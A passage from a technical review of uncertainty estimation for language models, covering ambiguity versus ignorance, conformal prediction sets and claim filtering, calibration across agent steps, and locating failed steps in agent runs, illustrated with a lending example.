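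Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, do not change the input. They have a second model read ten answers to it and label the source of uncertainty as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, for example, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who followed him. The answers show that the model knew the facts and that "in 1920" was ambiguous. To check the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled new answers. Uncertainty fell a great deal for questions labelled ambiguous and hardly at all for those labelled as knowledge gaps.

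### Whether uncertainty scores tell ambiguity from ignorance

Most tests of uncertainty methods use clear questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that methods that do well on such questions perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. The second row of the table of two models shows a possible reason. One model predicts 0.5 because it has learned that two answers are equally likely, while the other predicts 0.5 because it hasn't learned which is more likely. No score computed from that prediction alone can tell the two models apart.

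*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a more controlled test, with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and the third is ambiguous because it lacks a detail needed to answer it. A model's response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification. The study covered 16 methods and five models, including GPT-4.1. The table shows the gain from discarding the most uncertain answers, on the same scale as for the diffusion models (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

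| Method | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Average token probability | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average across the models, all 16 methods did worse once there was a source of uncertainty other than missing knowledge. Uncertainty scores were too high for questions with several right answers, such as the earlier one about the number of jurors, and too low for ambiguous questions. When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, so the scores were even lower than for ordinary wrong answers. For example, a lender's model that assumes,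 without saying so, that $4,000 is a monthly income could write ten matching approval letters, with a semantic entropy of 0.

The main tests used models that answer without long reasoning. A smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only text, showed the same decline, so the problem persists in newer models.

Knowing which questions are ambiguous does help predict a model's errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a signal of ambiguity, which improved error prediction for every model and score it tried, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia. The signal has to be learned from questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, so a lender would have to label its own applications.

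### The dispute over the two categories

Some researchers conclude that the distinction itself is at fault. The best-known statement of this view comes from Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other.
2. So do accepted definitions of aleatoric uncertainty.
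3. In practice, estimates of the two measure nearly the same thing.
4. In a conversation, the same uncertainty can count as either.

They conclude that splitting uncertainty into these two numbers doesn't suit language models that talk with users.

For the first premise, Kirchhof and colleagues use the example of two models that give probabilities of 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement, measured by mutual information, it is at its maximum of 0.69. Another school defines it by how many models remain plausible. By that definition it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many. If every probability from 0 to 1 is still equally plausible, uncertainty is at its maximum by the second definition, but the mutual information is only 0.19. A third school looks at how close the input is to the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

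The second premise concerns models that are too simple. Suppose the risk of default falls with income up to a point and then rises again, but the lender fits a straight line. Some error will remain however much data the lender collects, so one school calls this error aleatoric. Another calls it epistemic because fitting a curve would remove it.

The evidence for the third premise comes from Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated both kinds of uncertainty with many methods, including deep ensembles. The two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic estimates.

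A model that sees only the application cannot reduce its uncertainty about the $4,000, but in a conversation it can do so by asking "Is that per month?" Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009, writing about engineering, that calling uncertainty aleatoric is ultimately the modeller's choice not to reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues take up this argument and propose studying instead what the user has left out, which follow-up questions to ask, and how to explain the remaining uncertainty in words.

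The first two premises are sound, and later work on language models has added to the confusion. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) lists unclear goals in a prompt as a source of epistemic uncertainty, whereas Hou and colleagues treat an ambiguous prompt as the main example of aleatoric uncertainty. Contradictory definitions are a reason to state which one is in use, but they don't make every definition useless. The third premise is weaker for language models. The correlations shown in detail come from image classification, and two different quantities can rise together because hard inputs tend to have more of both. In the AmbigQA test, separating out the uncertainty due to ambiguity worked much better than using the total.

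In the same paper, Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms convey a rough idea quickly and are still useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label next, because labelling helps only if the uncertainty is reducible. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on it, for instance by passing every decision whose uncertainty is above a threshold to a person. They ask only that researchers state what they mean by the terms and what they want the estimate for.

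Liang and colleagues reply to the argument about conversations by making the context explicit. Once the inputs, possible outputs and class of models are fixed, the decomposition is well defined, and the boundary between uncertainty about the model and uncertainty in the question moves only when one of these changes. For example, two groups of borrowers may overlap completely on income but separate once the lender also knows their debts. On this view, a follow-up question changes the input, so the label can change without contradiction. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but the boundary can still move in practice, because a lender can nearly always ask for another document.

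Other researchers have replaced the two categories with causes that call for different actions. *Why Don't You Know?* separates missing knowledge, several valid answers and ambiguous input. Taparia and colleagues separate ambiguous input, missing knowledge and the randomness of sampling, and they warn that the three overlap and can't be added up to a total. Their scheme is more useful to the lender, which can test each cause by acting on it. The lender can add the missing time period to the application, add the relevant policy to the prompt, or sample again with both additions in place, and see which change makes the decisions agree. If the decisions agreed from the start, the lender should still try both readings of the $4,000, because every decision may be based on the same unstated reading.

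## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Most uncertainty scores, such as a semantic entropy of 0.33, don't translate into an error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, uses such a score to build a set of answers that contains a correct one at a rate the user chooses. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains a correct answer.

### Split conformal prediction for a classifier

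The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs examples that the classifier did not train on. Suppose the lender has 99 past applications for which it knows the right decision, and it accepts an error rate α of 10%.

1. For each held-out application, compute a score that is high when the classifier did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
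3. For a new application, try every label and keep those whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An application with a probability of 0.83 for "decline" gets only that label. One with 0.6 for "decline" and 0.4 for "approve" gets both, and the lender can pass the application to a person.

If the new application is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together (leaving ties aside). The set contains the correct label exactly when that score is in the lowest 90 places, so the probability that it does is 90%.

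The assumption behind this argument is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Random draws from one population satisfy it. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, state the theorem for exchangeable cases and a scoring rule that stays fixed during calibration:

P(the set for case n + 1 contains its correct label) ≥ 1 − α

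The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good. A poor classifier produces larger sets, but the inequality still holds.

This is a marginal guarantee, so it holds on average over new cases and not for each one. If 80% of applicants are employees and their sets have 95% coverage, coverage for the 20% who are self-employed could be only 70%, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also averages over the choice of held-out examples. With 99 of them, the true coverage varies from one choice to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

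### What changes when the answer is text

Step 3 is impractical because nobody can try every possible letter. Step 1 is also a problem, because a loan application has many acceptable replies instead of one correct label. Researchers replace the label with an admission function, which is 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for any other. A person or a program has to judge which replies are acceptable. The held-out prompts must also be exchangeable with future ones, which may not hold because people keep asking new things.

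A lender that needs only "approve", "decline" or "ask for documents" can avoid most of this. It can sample 20 replies, extract the decision from each, and use each decision's share of the replies as its probability. This requires only access to the model's text output, and the theorem applies in full. Because the possible decisions are known in advance, the prediction set can include one that never appeared in the samples, whereas a set for free text can contain only what the model has written.

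### Sampling until the set probably holds an acceptable reply

Quach and colleagues calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

1. Sample a reply.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold or its similarity to a reply already in the set is above another.
3. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence that the set holds an acceptable reply has reached a third threshold.

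The algorithm also stops after a fixed number of samples, which was 20 in their experiments. To choose the thresholds, they try many combinations on held-out prompts and count how often the final set has no acceptable reply. A statistical test then rules out combinations whose true failure rate might exceed the target ε. With 200 held-out prompts, a target of 10% and only one combination to test, the combination passes if it fails on at most 12 prompts, because one with a true failure rate of 10% would do that well only 3% of the time. The limit must be stricter when they test many combinations.

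The sets contain an acceptable reply for at least 1 − ε of new prompts, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out prompts. In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia with δ at 5%, the average failure rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. Counting samples requires only the model's text output, but on trivia it gave sets more than twice as large, on average, as confidence measures based on the model's probabilities.

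The contents of the sets depend on the admission function. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if its word overlap with a human-written one passed a cut-off, so their guarantee for summaries covers sufficient overlap, not accuracy.

### When none of the samples is right

If each sample independently had a 0.4 probability of being acceptable, five samples would include an acceptable one more than 90% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never produces an acceptable reply to the question.

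Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest error rate that a given number of samples allows. Suppose that for 15 of the 99 held-out applications, none of the 20 samples is acceptable. Even a set that keeps every sample fails on those 15, and the rule for choosing the threshold counts the new case as one more failure, which gives (15 + 1)/100 = 16%. The lender can therefore get a guarantee of 84% but not 90%. (The paper puts this floor at 15/100, but its own threshold rule needs the extra 1.)

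They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets. Coverage typically missed the target when the target was beyond the floor, and closely tracked or exceeded it otherwise. Taking more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less. Changing the confidence score changed the size of the sets but hardly affected coverage.

The floor can be very high. The method in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses only sampled text. A model writes five versions of a question and answers each ten times, and the method then groups the 50 answers by meaning and ranks the groups by size. A held-out question's score is the share of answers in the groups ranked above the correct one. If the groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers and the second is correct, the score is 0.6. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B at a 90% coverage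 target.

| Dataset | Questions with a correct answer among the samples | Coverage | Average number of answers in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Azizi tested three models on these six datasets. Coverage ranged from 21% to 94% and reached the target in only two of the 18 combinations. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples, which is the maximum for any set of those samples. Using a larger model raised that share only slightly, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B across the datasets.

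The SimpleQA row is the most worrying because the sets looked confident, with fewer than two answers on average, but 63% of them omitted the correct answer. As with semantic entropy, a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer appears certain.

These results are consistent with the theorem. A classifier's set can always grow until it contains every label, but a set of samples can contain only the answers that were sampled. If few questions lack a correct sample, the guarantee holds and those questions count toward the permitted errors. If too many do, the theorem gives no guarantee at the chosen error rate. Quach and colleagues' algorithm then returns no thresholds, which is safer than returning sets that only look valid.

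Azizi also proves a coverage guarantee of 1 − α that applies only to questions with a correct answer among the samples, but a user can't tell which questions those are. A classifier that tried to identify them from the question alone selected a group with average coverage of 74%, compared with 65% for all questions. Another option is to warn users that the correct answer may be missing. Azizi's detector did this for 46% of questions, and the warning was justified for 57% of those. Counting justified warnings as successes raised "coverage" to 92%, but a user who gets a warning instead of a correct answer may not consider that a success.

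### Deleting claims until the rest is correct

A lender can send only one letter, so a set of five possible letters is not much use to it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single reply and make it less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct for every birthplace in Kentucky, so a vague statement works like a large prediction set. Their algorithm makes a reply vaguer by deleting claims:

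1. Split each held-out reply into separate claims, and have people mark each one as true or false.
2. Score every claim, for example by the share of five fresh replies that also make it.
3. Record the highest score of any false claim in each reply.
4. Sort these numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In a new reply, delete every claim whose score is not above the threshold.

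Suppose a held-out letter makes three true claims that score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and a false one that scores 0.6. The letter's number is 0.6, the score of its false claim. A threshold of 0.6 would remove that claim, but also the true one that scores 0.4. With 99 held-out letters and an α of 10%, the threshold is again the 90th smallest number. If the cases are exchangeable, at least 90% of filtered letters contain no false claim. Scoring claims by fresh replies requires only text.

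Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions from Google users and for maths problems, filtering raised the share of correct replies by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 75%. It removed about a quarter of the claims for the questions and a tenth for the maths.

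Deleting claims one by one suits biographies better than reasoning, where a step may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring that the remaining steps still support one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method requires knowing which steps depend on which, information that may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples replies that already have high scores instead of deleting claims afterwards. One of its proofs equates the product of the scores with the probability that the whole reply is correct. This requires the scores to be calibrated, an assumption that Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem does not need.

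### Guarantees for each type of prompt

Coverage can average 90% and still be poor on some subjects. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that the error rate of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on biographies varied with how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. They replaced the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt, using quantile regression, which predicts a percentile instead of an average. If the features are group labels, the guarantee holds within every group the user names in advance. The lender could then have 90% coverage for both employees and the self-employed. It would need at least nine held-out cases in each group, because with eight the formula calls for the ninth smallest score, which does not exist.

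On the biographies, this kept the error rate at its target however popular the page was, by deleting more claims about obscure people. But the target was lenient, allowing up to three false claims per biography. Even grouping can't provide a guarantee for each individual prompt. Cherian and colleagues cite proofs that such a guarantee is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, unless the sets are too large to be useful.

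They also tried to keep more of the text. On medical questions with a 90% target, the original scoring method kept 24% of the claims in GPT-3.5's replies, and a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. To keep at least 70%, they let the promised probability vary between prompts. A reply about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its claims at a promised probability of 90% but almost none at 63%. The promised probabilities ran from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, so the user knows the risk. But a one-in-three chance of a false statement would be too high for a lender's refusal letters.

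*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) continues this work. It keeps the guarantee of average coverage and reports more even coverage across kinds of prompt in experiments, but it does not guarantee coverage for each kind.

### Replies with nothing left in them

A filter can also satisfy the theorem by deleting everything, since an empty letter contains no false claims. Suppose 60 of 100 filtered letters are empty and 30 of the other 40 are entirely true. The lender still meets its 90% target, but the 60 empty letters are useless and only 75% of the rest are correct.

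Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend reporting the share of replies that aren't empty, how many of those are correct, and whether they still contain enough to answer the question. They gave models reference texts and tested the filter on biographies, maths problems and search questions. At high factuality targets, all the scoring methods they compared kept few of the true claims. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims, and a small entailment model did at least as well as the language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. A lender therefore need not pay for a large model to run the filter.

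How much text remains after filtering depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In an example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, the true claim "There is a wine glass on the table" scored 0.927, just below the threshold of 0.940.

The guarantee also covers only whether the claims are true, not whether they are faithful. "The applicant missed six payments" can pass the filter even if the missed payments had no effect on the decision.

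### When new prompts differ from the held-out ones

If exchangeability fails, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose 20% of new applications are of a kind missing from the held-out ones, and the sets are wrong for all of them. Coverage then falls from 90% to 72%, and the procedure doesn't detect the drop.

Chen and colleagues produced such a failure by calibrating on claims from GPT-4 and then filtering text from Qwen3-4B. The share of correct replies could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target, but it kept far fewer true claims and was less robust with other models.

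In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new replies with plausible false ones. Correctness dropped sharply as the proportion rose. Adding enough false claims to the held-out replies restored the target, but then many more replies came out empty. This makes the guarantee valid but less useful, and it requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect. The assumption is even harder to defend for agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that data from many steps of interaction are generally not independent draws from one distribution.

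### A judge that is wrong 5% of the time

Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims themselves, after finding extensive errors in earlier work by paid annotators. Larger studies use language models as judges. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check claims about medicine, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared its labels with human labels.

Mohri and Hashimoto note that their theorem holds for any judge, including an automated one. If the judge is unreliable, however, the theorem guarantees only how often the judge accepts a letter, not how often the letter is correct. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of filtered letters and misjudges 5% of all filtered letters. Between 85% and 95% of the filtered letters are then correct. The share is 85% if the judge errs only by accepting incorrect letters. It is about 94% if the judge is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect letters,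 because most letters are correct and so most mistakes are wrongful rejections.

The judge's error rate matters more when it assesses claims one at a time. If it rejects 5% of true claims at random, a letter with ten true claims has a 40% chance of appearing to contain a false one. To meet a 90% target, the filter could keep only about two claims per letter, even if the model never made a mistake. The guarantee would be valid, but the filter would remove most of the lender's text.

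With sampled sets, wrongful acceptances are more harmful, because a single one makes the whole set count as a success. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently of one another. If all 20 samples for a question are wrong, the judge still accepts at least one of them 64% of the time. If 15% of questions have no correct sample, the failure rate appears to be about 5%, so a 90% target looks achievable even though true coverage can't exceed 85%. In practice many of the samples would be near-copies, so the judge would have fewer independent chances to accept a wrong answer. But a judge that has learned the same falsehoods as the model may accept the wrong answers that the model repeats most often.

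The lender can allow for this by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts on whole letters or sets. If the judge is wrong about no more than 5% of them, calibrating to 95% using the judge's verdicts ensures that at least 90% of the letters or sets are correct.

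## Confidence over a chain of steps

A classifier makes one prediction per application, so the lender has one confidence score to check. An agent that has to convert a foreign salary and apply the lending policy before it writes the letter can go wrong at any step. The lender mostly needs to know the probability that the whole task ends in the right decision, which can be much lower than the probability that any one step succeeds. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time.

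### Calibrated steps and a miscalibrated task

In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and tasks. Let cₜ be the confidence in step t. It is calibrated on the same condition as a classifier's confidence: for every p,

P(step t succeeds | cₜ = p) = p

Let rₜ be an estimate, made after step t, of the probability that the whole task will succeed. This estimate is calibrated if, for every r and separately for every t,

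P(task succeeds | rₜ = r) = r

The second probability covers only the runs that last at least t steps.

Multiplying calibrated step confidences can give a confidence for the whole task that is too low or too high, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. A constant confidence of 1/2 is then calibrated for both steps, and the product is 1/4. If one coin flip makes both steps succeed or both fail, the task succeeds half the time, so 1/4 is too low. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the task never succeeds, so 1/4 is too high.

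For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the true rate is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first coin case and −1 in the second. For an intermediate case, suppose the agent converts the salary correctly 90% of the time and applies the policy correctly 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. The product is 0.72, but the true rate is 0.72 + 0.5 · 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.78. The policy step succeeds 87% of the time after a correct conversion and only 20% of the time after a wrong one. Multiplying 0.9 by that 87% gives the right answer, so the lender needs the chance that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

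The coin result depends on what counts as a successful step. So far, a step has counted as successful if it achieved its own goal. Under a stricter label, which Lin and colleagues also consider, a step succeeds only if the task can still succeed afterwards. If the coin always makes one step achieve its goal and the other miss it, the first step always fails under this label, because the second step misses its goal whenever the first achieves its own. The first step's calibrated confidence is therefore 0, and so is the product, which now matches the task's true chance of success. But nobody can observe this label while the task runs, because the lender is still trying to estimate whether the task can succeed.

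The stricter label does not always remove the problem, although Lin and colleagues write that it does. If a single coin flip makes both steps right or both wrong, the label changes nothing. A confidence of 1/2 is still calibrated for each step, and the product is still 1/4, although the probability that both steps are right is 1/2.

### Overconfidence late in a task

To measure task calibration on real runs, Lin and colleagues had agents state at every step how likely they were to complete the task. They compared each forecast with the final outcome and computed the expected calibration error over all the forecasts pooled, which they call the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question. Two others carried out household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, a gap is the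 average forecast minus the success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Tasks completed | Calibration error, all steps pooled | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

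All four models were more overconfident late in a task than early, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. A score pooled over all steps can hide this. Suppose every forecast is 0.7, and the task succeeds after 80% of 80 early forecasts and 30% of 20 late ones. The overall success rate is 70%, so the pooled error is 0, but the late forecasts are too high by 0.4. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues recalibrated the Qwen2.5-32B forecasts with one correction for all steps, the pooled error fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed.

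They also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number and how often other runs succeeded from that step. On HotpotQA, the Qwen model's forecasts ranked successful runs slightly better than the baseline did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) but had a larger calibration error. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the baseline, which did no better than chance, but their calibration error was more than 0.2 higher.

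On ALFWorld, the step number did best on every measure. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while the stated forecasts scored 0.53 and 0.29. The step number is informative there because successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones use up the 50 steps. Llama's 0.29 is below chance, so its higher forecasts tended to accompany failure. Pooling may explain part of this too, because Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to above 0.8 in the last ten, when few of the remaining runs would succeed.

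ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that can determine whether an action took the agent further from its goal. Lin and colleagues counted only such actions as errors. Over 20 steps, the product of Qwen's step success rates was 0.49, while the actual rate of completing all 20 without an error was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. The steps therefore tended to succeed or fail together, as in the first coin case.

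Both ALFWorld models also stated too little confidence in their individual actions, while their late forecasts for the task were too high. The lender therefore can't infer the calibration of the task forecasts from that of the action confidences, or the reverse.

### Other ways to estimate whether a task will succeed

The confidence of a whole chain can be the last, lowest or average step confidence instead of the product. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares these three options. For steps with confidences of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, they give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.82, while the product is 0.51.

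How the step scores are combined can matter more than which score is used. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on four sets of customer-service and other tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability of the model's actions predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, while the probability of its first action alone had an AUROC of 0.23.

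An agent's final message may only report what it claims to have done, so Bouchard and Chauhan checked consistency by running each task three more times and comparing the actions. One of their measures divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run fetches a credit report and converts a salary, and another does both and also looks up the policy, the score is 2/3. Using the best variant for each combination of model and dataset, comparing actions had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for asking the model to assess its own run and 0.63 for token probabilities. All three figures are inflated because the best variants were picked after the results were known. Self-assessment needs only one extra call, so it is the more practical choice unless the lender has the budget to repeat whole tasks. Repeats also have to take place in a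 test environment, because otherwise each run might send the applicant a letter.

However, self-assessments can be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then had agents built on the same models judge the results. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, but the ag ​ents judging its work estimated a 73% chance of success on average. The figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code, though the differences could be due to chance. During the work, confidence fell in most of the GPT and Claude runs, but it fell by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop could not have been used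 to stop failing runs early.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, and rescaling the original estimates instead reduced the error to 0.01. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may be more or less overconfident.

A trained estimator can do better when the new tasks resemble the old ones. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarize the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numbers, such as how much confidence changes between steps, and fit a simple formula to past outcomes. On a set of difficult science questions, the formula had a calibration error of 0.10, against 0.42 for the average token probability of the last step. Temperature scaling of that last-step probability reduced its error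 to 0.14, so fitting a single number achieved much of the gain. When they trained the formula on simple factual questions and applied it to the science questions, the error rose to 0.30. A formula trained on multiple-choice exams had an error of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, another hard exam.

The quality of an agent's confidence affects how much human review the lender still has to pay for. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability with human review required people to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, because the review process was better at finding Sonnet's errors.

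### Uncertainty that comes from outside the model

An agent also depends on things that a classifier never touches. Lin and colleagues add three sources of uncertainty to the usual aleatoric and epistemic ones:

- Tools and environments can return wrong, partial or outdated information. A credit bureau might send last year's record, or the lending policy might change during a task that takes several days.
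- Errors carry forward. An incorrect salary becomes an input to every later step, and nothing in those steps need look wrong.
- Other agents can pass on mistakes as confident claims, and agents that share a base model may all make the same one.

If a credit record is outdated, sampling the model again doesn't reveal the error. Ten runs that read the same record may all refuse the loan for the same reason, with a semantic entropy of 0. To find the error, the agent has to check the record against another source. Such errors also complicate the dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because they are outside the model but the agent can reduce them by acting.

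Guarantees also weaken over many steps. If the prediction set at each of ten steps misses the right action 5% of the time, the only general guarantee for the whole task is that at most 50% of runs contain a miss.

When a person should step in depends partly on how easily a mistake can be undone, so even a well-calibrated risk of failure isn't enough to decide it. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. For the lender, a check just before the letter goes out is more useful than one just after, even if the estimated risk is the same.

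### Finding the step that went wrong

If an application is refused because the agent converted a salary incorrectly, no word in the application explains the refusal. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that the explanation should then cover the whole run, including the agent's actions and what the tools returned. They found that attribution scores could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with failure across many runs, but could not reliably show what went wrong in a particular run. A language model that read the logs could identify specific violations. Its results showed that agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, although this correlation doesn't prove that the lapses caused the failures.

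*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) ranks all the components of a run, including user messages, tool outputs, memory and system instructions, by their contribution to a behaviour. Most other studies look for one faulty step. *DeFA* (2026) treats a step as the root cause if correcting it and letting the run continue would turn failure into success. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method identified step 16 as the root cause, which matched the human annotation. It uses a language model to judge what a correction would have changed, and doesn't rerun the task.

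The definition also shares a weakness with leave-one-out. If two mistakes are each enough to cause a wrong refusal, neither counts as the root cause. This may be one reason labels are hard to obtain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step annotations as costly and often ambiguous.

The standard test, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A language model reads the log of a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. It can read the whole log at once, judge one step at a time, or repeatedly split the log in half and choose the half that contains the error. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave the test to recent models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

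| Model | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs | Correct agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

These results are far better than guessing, but on long logs every model named the wrong step more often than the right one. The percentages imply only 28 long logs, so one log changes a score by almost four points, and the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

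Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of seven small open models. On short logs, the probes found the faulty step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt for each model. They conclude that the models' hidden states contain information about the fault that is missing from their answers. The comparison is uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled failures and may have picked up which kinds of step tend to go wrong in this test. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that unmodified hidden states separate root causes from other steps only to a limited degree.

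In ALFWorld, where the planner identifies errors exactly, Lin and colleagues found that the first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The models' average confidence in that action was about 0.85. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but at most 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. If they are right, a run can fail because of an error the agent has already repaired, and correcting the final steps would not help.

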